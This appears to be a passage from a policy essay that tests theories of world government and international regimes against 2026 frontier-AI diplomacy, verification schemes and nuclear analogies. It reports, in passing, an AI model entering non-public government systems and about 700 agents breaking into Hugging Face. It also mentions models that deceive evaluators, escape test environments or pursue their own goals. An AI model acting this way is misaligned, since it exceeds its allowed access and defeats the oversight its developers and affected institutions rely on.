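Bessent was more specific, saying in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the leaders agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding in 2024, but only about nuclear weapons. The new promise covers much more, and neither government can check whether the other keeps it. Under the earlier arithmetic, a promise this hard to check holds only if neither side has much to gain by breaking it. That may be true for now, since few generals want software to run a war, but it could change if automated forces began to win battles by reacting faster.

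Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead. Chan also considered a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules on China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

### Did the incidents of 2026 trigger the calls?

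In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during training and evaluation. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In July, about 700 of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that calls for independent evaluations and common standards grew more urgent afterwards.

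Most of the bodies in this section were founded or proposed before the incidents, so the incidents cannot have been their origin. Governments had already opened the Council of Europe convention for signature, created the UN panel and launched Pax Silica. The WAICO signing took place in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, but China had proposed the organisation a year earlier. Even the US–China dialogue was already under discussion in May, and in June OpenAI had proposed a body to coordinate a slowdown.

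The timing of the autumn's appeals and agreements proves little by itself, as with the crises that preceded older institutions. If serious AI incidents occurred at random three times a year on average, the chance of at least one in the three months before any given date would be 1 − e⁻⁰·⁷⁵, or about 53 per cent.

The content of the agreements is better evidence. In May the two governments had discussed only a dialogue, but in September the United States proposed a way to report incidents, which a government might want after seeing hundreds of agents break into another company's systems. The roughly 400 scientists who called for international oversight in October singled out cyberattacks, the ability shown in the July incident. The incidents therefore probably influenced what people asked for. They may also have hastened the September appeal, but testing that would require the kind of records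 Keohane demands, showing what the 22 leaders were thinking.

Trump's change of tone may also have a domestic cause. KJZZ reports that he announced the guardrails while facing growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace his cyber director. If fear of such failures moved him, this also gives some support to Chesterman's idea that crises drive change. But so far the crisis has produced only a promise to negotiate, and no government has accepted a limit on the systems that caused the alarm.

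### What governments want from a body

Chinese officials present WAICO as a way to practise multilateralism and share the benefits of AI with countries that lack it. They also have self-interested reasons. China objects to safety measures that could stop it from catching up, an understandable worry when its rival controls the best chips, and free models can win it customers and influence. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* describes Chinese officials and executives in Geneva offering open models to ministers from countries such as Pakistan and Zambia, and compares the offers to the cheap panels that helped Chinese companies dominate the solar market.

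Many people in Washington regard the American lead in AI as a safety measure in itself. Bessent calls it the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for slowing development in September but also wrote that a Chinese lead would endanger the world. American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying the output of US models, probably with their government's knowledge. Beijing calls the accusation groundless, but officials who believe it will doubt that China would keep a promise that is harder to check. Still, an American lead does not protect other countries from accidents in American laboratories, where the incidents that alarmed people in 2026 originated.

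European governments link AI rules to human rights and democracy, so the bodies they favour tend to admit members that share these values. This makes it easier to agree on demanding rules, but it leaves out most of the world, including China. Europeans also depend on technology they do not control. Many Pax Silica signatories want assurances that they will keep access to American models, after the US government held back Anthropic's Fable 5. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that middle powers can improve their position by linking existing initiatives and agreeing on common safety baselines, but adds that this will not end American and Chinese dominance.

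For many developing countries, the more immediate risk is having no AI industry and no influence over the rules. About 2.2 billion people are still offline. In Geneva, someone asked the president of the General Assembly how the UN could give the Global South real power over AI's rules instead of "a performative seat at the table". A free Chinese model can appeal to these countries, particularly after American export controls cut off paying customers abroad with little warning. But a country that runs a Chinese model depends on a foreign developer for the next one. These countries do not act as a bloc, since Brazil helped found WAICO while Argentina and Chile joined Pax Silica.

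### Rivals or the start of a common authority?

WAICO would count as competitive regime creation in Morse and Keohane's sense only if it challenged the rules of existing institutions. China had reason to be dissatisfied with those institutions, since it belonged to neither the network of safety institutes nor the Western groups that require members to share certain values. But WAICO has published no rule that contradicts theirs, and Chinese statements still describe the UN as the main place for making global rules.

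Guey and colleagues call WAICO a competitor to the Western clubs, but they think the evidence best fits a forum where developing countries can agree on a common position and take it to larger bodies, or "a caucus with an address". A caucus would not meet Morse and Keohane's definition unless it began to write or block rules. WAICO may do so once it has a staff and a budget, so it is reasonable to predict competitive regime creation but too early to say it has happened.

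Pax Silica fits the theory even less well. The United States did not found it after losing an argument inside another institution, and it concerns supply chains more than rules for AI. Gruber's idea of go-it-alone power explains it better. The United States and a few chip-making partners can benefit from an arrangement among themselves, and others then join because they fear losing access. The ten governments that joined in June 2026 may well have preferred that nobody had to ask for assurances.

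Wendt's theory predicts that threatened or excluded states will act first. This is consistent with the calls for control of frontier AI in September, which came mostly from leaders of countries that cannot protect themselves from systems built elsewhere. The theory also requires the strongest states to respond by accepting a common authority, but the evidence suggests they are not doing so. Washington and Beijing have made only vague promises to each other and left third countries out, while competing for partners.

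The United States and China can still agree on common rules while they compete. Semafor reports that China led the drafting of UN regulations on automated driving, which all the major car-making powers supported. Those regulations solved a coordination problem, since every manufacturer gains if its cars can cross borders. Participants in the Brookings meeting thought that progress at the UN would depend on the two countries cooperating on particular issues, such as how to respond when a downloadable model causes an incident. Such cooperation would give governments some shared practice in handling AI risks, but each government would still decide which models its companies may train.

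## Whether frontier AI meets the conditions each account requires

Wendt's theory requires that rivalry between states keep making weapons more dangerous, and governments do treat frontier AI as a contest. After his September 2026 summit with Xi, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Rivalry can also raise the danger in less obvious ways. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety spending can increase overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

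Much of this rivalry is commercial, however. OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for customers even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other, so ending anarchy would not by itself end the race. AI could also do great harm without a war, if a developer lost control of a system. Fear of such accidents might lead governments to cooperate, but out of shared interest, as in Keohane's theory, and not because war had become too destructive.

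Wendt also expects dangerous technology to spread until weak states and armed groups can threaten the Great Powers. AI fits this expectation better than nuclear weapons do. North Korea tested its first bomb 61 years after the United States. In early December 2026, the best downloadable AI model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

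An old AI model may fail against defences that a newer model has strengthened, whereas an old nuclear bomb can still destroy a city. The spread of AI therefore helps weak actors do harm without making them as powerful as strong ones. The harm could still be severe in biology, because a software update cannot protect a population from a pathogen.

Excluded states are also pressing their case. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the General Assembly in September that the new power was "highly-concentrated" and that developing countries must share in the benefits, as ITWeb's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* reports. These countries mostly want access to the technology and a say in its rules. Wendt's argument holds only if they keep pressing until a common power guarantees their standing by force, but a government may well stop once it has cheap models and a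 seat on a panel.

Time is a more serious problem. Wendt guessed that a world state would take 100 to 200 years to form, while the ranking of the leading AI models can change within months. He could reply that speed doesn't matter because he claims only that one will form eventually, but that reply works only if the world can later undo whatever happens in the meantime.

### A single power with a decisive lead

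One state might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, warns that AI could give a state a "strategic monopoly" that overturns the nuclear balance. A state with such an advantage could then stop every other AI programme by threats or war, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

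The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton need not be a world state in Wendt's sense, because Wendt requires the monopoly of force to be legitimate and Bostrom does not. Dario Amodei has described a hopeful version, in which democracies use their lead in AI to secure an "eternal 1991", a lasting form of the advantage they held when the Cold War ended.

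A small lead could become a large one if growth keeps speeding up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that this can happen even when every country follows the same growth path. Suppose country A's economy takes four years to double, then two years, then one, then six months, and country B follows exactly one year behind. A is 19 per cent larger than B after four years, twice as large after seven, and nearly three times as large after seven and a half. If both had kept doubling every four years, the difference would have stayed at 19 per cent.

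Wendt argues that world conquest would not last because the conquered would eventually break away. One of his reasons is that ruling by coercion takes more resources than ruling by consent. AI could greatly reduce what coercion requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a dictator today needs a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, but would not need them if obedient AI could do their work. Regimes have often fallen when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, and automated forces might never refuse.

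Wendt's other reason, Hegel's dissatisfied master, is little obstacle here, because such a ruler can look for esteem among his own citizens.

Wendt can still argue that unequal rule is unstable in the long run, but such rule could last a very long time. If rebels have a 2 per cent chance of success in each decade, an empire has an even chance of lasting about 340 years. If surveillance and automated forces cut the rebels' chance to 0.02 per cent, that period rises to about 35,000 years.

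AI could also weaken the safeguards inside a world state that its members had joined willingly. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) argues that theories of good government assume a rough parity of understanding between rulers and ruled. Without that parity, separate checks on power start to fail together, because they all depend on the same ability to oversee the ruler. The paper is about an AI system that governs, but people who governed with the help of such a system, and kept it from everyone else, would create much the same problem. Wendt's final stage would therefore need limits on the AI that the world state could use.

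There are good reasons to doubt that anyone will gain such a lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI may improve too steadily for any one step to be decisive, so the leader's rivals would be only slightly behind. It also predicts that states that fear being dominated will turn to sabotage or military attack before anyone gains a decisive lead. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, found that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and he expects AI secrets to leak in the same way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that advanced systems will probably have goals of their own, in which case the state that built them might not control its advantage.

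Raschka's three-month gap supports the sceptics, for now. Trump claimed a lead of at least a year, which could also be true if he was counting models that American companies have not released. Neither figure is enough to show whether a lead would be decisive, because in the example above A's lead was always one year and only its effect changed. On this evidence, a decisive lead does not seem the most likely outcome, but the possibility of one is enough to damage Wendt's theory. If unequal rule could last indefinitely, world politics would have more than one stable end state, and a world state based on equal recognition would not be inevitable.

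### What regulators can order

Whether frontier AI meets the conditions of the network account depends largely on what regulators can require at home. The US scheme for examining models before release is voluntary, and Chesterman notes that the government has classified its benchmarking process. Amodei has proposed placing an independent evaluator with continuing access to training inside each laboratory, but no current US regulation requires this.

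China's regulators have more formal power. They can inspect training data and algorithms, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. These binding rules apply to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, so they might not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use. A newer Chinese framework covers models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is only guidance. China also remains outside the network of AI safety institutes, so officials with some of the strongest powers do not take part in its meetings.

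Some of the work of governing frontier AI is a coordination problem, such as agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, because no government loses much by adopting another's definition. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

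Limits on training look more like an enforcement problem, but *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that states face a trust dilemma instead. As in the earlier case where a state that cheats alone gets 2 instead of 5, each side complies if it trusts the other enough. If *p* is the chance that the other side complies, complying is worth 3*p* and cheating is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so complying is better when *p* is above one half. If cheating alone brought 2.9, *p* would have to be above about 91 per cent.

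Networks of scientists might persuade leaders that winning the race would bring them less than they think, and networks of officials who test models together might give each side more confidence in the other. Trump's remarks suggest that the scientists have not yet persuaded him.

*High vs. Low AGI* (Max 2025) gives a reason to expect little from contacts between engineers and regulators in different countries. These specialists work with foreign colleagues on specific problems, while political leaders judge a rival state from a distance and in more ideological terms. Max cites Tom Casier's finding that the European Union and Russia kept trading energy during a deep strategic crisis, but the trade did not ease the crisis. By analogy, Max predicts that governments may cooperate indefinitely on technical standards for AI while competing over the most powerful systems. The record of the AI institutes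 since 2023 fits this prediction fairly well.

### How few must agree, and how soon they would notice

The small number of parties favours a bargain. The United States and China have nearly all the leading developers, so a limit on frontier training could begin with an agreement between them. The hardware supply is concentrated too. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, locates the critical suppliers of advanced chips in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start a registry of the most advanced chips.

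These five could make training harder for almost anyone, but they could not by themselves enforce a limit on China. American export controls on advanced chips began in October 2022, but four years later a Chinese model was three months behind the best closed models.

How soon the parties could detect cheating is much less certain. Under the earlier arithmetic, they must discover it before the cheat's advantage becomes irreversible. Belfield notes that the most capable systems take months to train. Suppose a secret training run takes four months and inspectors have the same chance of finding it each month. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching it before it ends, they would need a 44 per cent chance each month, since the chance of missing it in all four months would then be 0.56⁴, or about 0.1.

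Large training runs may be detectable by their power use, but this will probably get harder as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which analysts might notice in the power grid. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce as much, so a state might generate the power secretly. The amount of computation chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same training run would need only about 12 megawatts five years later, and the world already had some 500 data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity in 2023.

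A state could also spread a training run over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says this would make inspection harder, although whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could still expose it. Better algorithms also make inspection harder because they let a smaller cluster do the same work, so an agreement might eventually have to limit research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, some designed to find covert projects. No international inspectorate has ever had to find a hidden training run, so nobody knows whether 44 per cent a month is realistic.

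### Companies as a difficulty for every account

All three accounts focus on governments and their officials, yet companies decide which frontier models to build, how quickly, and when to release them. Chesterman argues that states' authority therefore no longer matches the most important sources of power. He gives the example of the Global Digital Compact, adopted by UN members in 2024, in which states committed to making their digital legislation comply with human rights law but only "called on" technology companies to respect those rights.

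Companies pose a different difficulty for each account. In Wendt's theory, people and the states they form struggle for recognition, and a company that wants customers and profits has no clear place in that struggle. In Slaughter's account, officials need the consent of the companies they are supposed to examine. In the bargaining account, a government promises restraint on behalf of companies that may later lobby against that restraint, as the banks did over capital requirements.

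Governments, however, have not lost control. Chesterman recalls that in January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models (the numbers that make up a trained system), and that the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule. Washington still had the power to restrict exports but was less willing to use it. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that at the Security Council in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for international safety standards, while the US government opposed a global regulatory body. Companies often support regulation in general and fight particular proposals, so the speeches are weak evidence of what these two would accept. Still, the US government's opposition shows that the companies are not the only obstacle.

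Chesterman makes his argument in a review of Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). Maas is more hopeful about the existing regime complex, arguing that its overlapping institutions can experiment, learn from one another and accommodate a world with several centres of power. He is sceptical of bans on AI techniques, because most also have harmless uses, and prefers to focus on capabilities.

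Chesterman calls this a "very glass-half full analysis". He thinks the main thing missing is a set of red lines, particularly against AI that nobody can control or contain. He would also add transparency rules that make every system's actions traceable to a person, company or state. A regime complex could write these rules, but governments would still have to enforce them.

### The nuclear model

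Most proposals for stronger international bodies borrow from nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that do so and found that critics usually point to the differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software, it develops faster, private companies lead it, and experts disagree about its dangers. Chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect, and anyone can copy a trained model once its developer has released it. Hatz replies that the comparison can still provide useful concepts, help identify likely failures and make people take ambitious ideas seriously. These benefits justify studying nuclear history, but they don't give us reason to expect that a nuclear-style agency will appear.

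One of the reviewed works bears on how such an agency could arise. In it, Boudreaux and colleagues trace the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the superpowers' vulnerability to each other. They doubt that governments will reach a comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable situation would look like.

Belfield offers the most detailed version of the nuclear model, with four institutions that would reinforce one another.

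| Institution | Model | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Licensing of nuclear plants | Require risk assessments before large training runs and tests before release |
| International AI Agency | The IAEA | Set common standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits |
| Secure Chips Agreement | The Non-Proliferation Treaty | Deny advanced chips to states that the agency has not found compliant |
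| US-led allied partnership | The F-35 fighter programme | Train frontier models jointly |

Belfield expects these institutions to develop step by step, because existing rules will create pressure to close loopholes and stop free-riding. This is close to Ernst Haas's theory of spillover, and events since 2024 allow a partial test of it. The safety institutes tested new models and formed a network, as Belfield hoped. Governments were then supposed to agree on risk thresholds through the summits, but the Paris summit turned to promoting AI. In January 2025 Trump also revoked the American order that had required developers to report their largest training runs. The pressure to go further was too weak to survive a change of government in the United States, the country that mattered most.

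Chip supply is a stronger basis for the plan because a state that wants the chips has to accept the suppliers' terms, even if it dislikes them. This is another case of Gruber's go-it-alone power, which depends more on bargaining strength than on habits of cooperation.

### A UN body that convenes states

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models proposes an institution that would, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The leaders behind the call also want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

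This would be the easiest to set up of the three bodies considered here. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, could create it by a vote, much as it created the scientific panel. The safety institutes could supply the tests and UN officials could supply much of the design, as the network account would predict.

The body's weakness is that it would depend on the developer or the developer's government to report that a model had crossed a threshold, because the developer would normally be the first to know. In New York, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said international cooperation should concentrate on sharing best practices.

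The body would also have only about three to seven months to act before anyone could obtain a similar capability, if that is how far downloadable models trail the leaders. Even the fairly easy conventions that followed Chernobyl took governments five months. If states waited to meet until a model crossed the threshold, they would probably finish too late, unless they had already agreed what they would then be obliged to do.

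### A verification agreement between Washington and Beijing

Keohane's theory fits this body best, since the United States and China would each accept limits in return for limits on the other. Both governments would first have to believe that they needed such a deal. Trump thinks the United States is winning, which is nearly the opposite of the sense of mutual vulnerability that preceded the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An accident that frightened both governments might persuade them that they need a deal sooner than China catching up would.

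The terms would also be hard to agree on. A freeze on training would preserve the American lead, and Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see such a proposal as fair. The United States might therefore have to offer something in return, perhaps access to advanced chips. Belfield similarly suggests letting countries that accept verification buy chips that export controls now deny them.

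Part of the inspection could also be built into the chips. Under what Belfield calls multiparty control, the chips for a large training run would work only after every party had approved the run cryptographically. This could prevent violations on those chips instead of detecting them months later. But China would have to rely on hardware that a foreign government could refuse to switch on, and the method would not cover chips that China made without it. Belfield thought an agency of US allies that excluded China was more likely, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage.

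Amodei told the Security Council that states could begin with narrow agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The United States and China both have good reason to keep such weapons from terrorists. If nuclear history is a guide, their first serious agreement may restrict others' use of AI much more than their own.

### An allied joint project

A joint project would have the most direct authority of the three, because it would run the training itself and could stop it. Belfield imagines the United States and its allies pooling money, chips and staff with the leading Western companies, somewhat as partner countries share the cost of the F-35. He ranks this plan against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. He places the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on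 feasibility.

One of those first places, for being non-adversarial, is doubtful. Belfield reasons that a project with a clear lead would have less need to rush and could signal its peaceful intentions more easily. But China is unlikely to find a coalition of its rivals less threatening than a single rival, and it would most fear the same lead that reassured the members. If that lead became decisive, the members could rule over everyone else on unequal terms.

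The bargain account again best explains how the project might begin. Belfield expected training to become so expensive that companies and governments would want to share the cost. So far the largest companies have funded it themselves, and they have little reason to merge with their competitors unless the US government makes them.

The allies have some leverage. Belfield considers a project without the United States that would combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Wendt expected small and middle-sized states to join together in this way when the Great Powers ignored them. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States to defend them against China, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France could take over that role.
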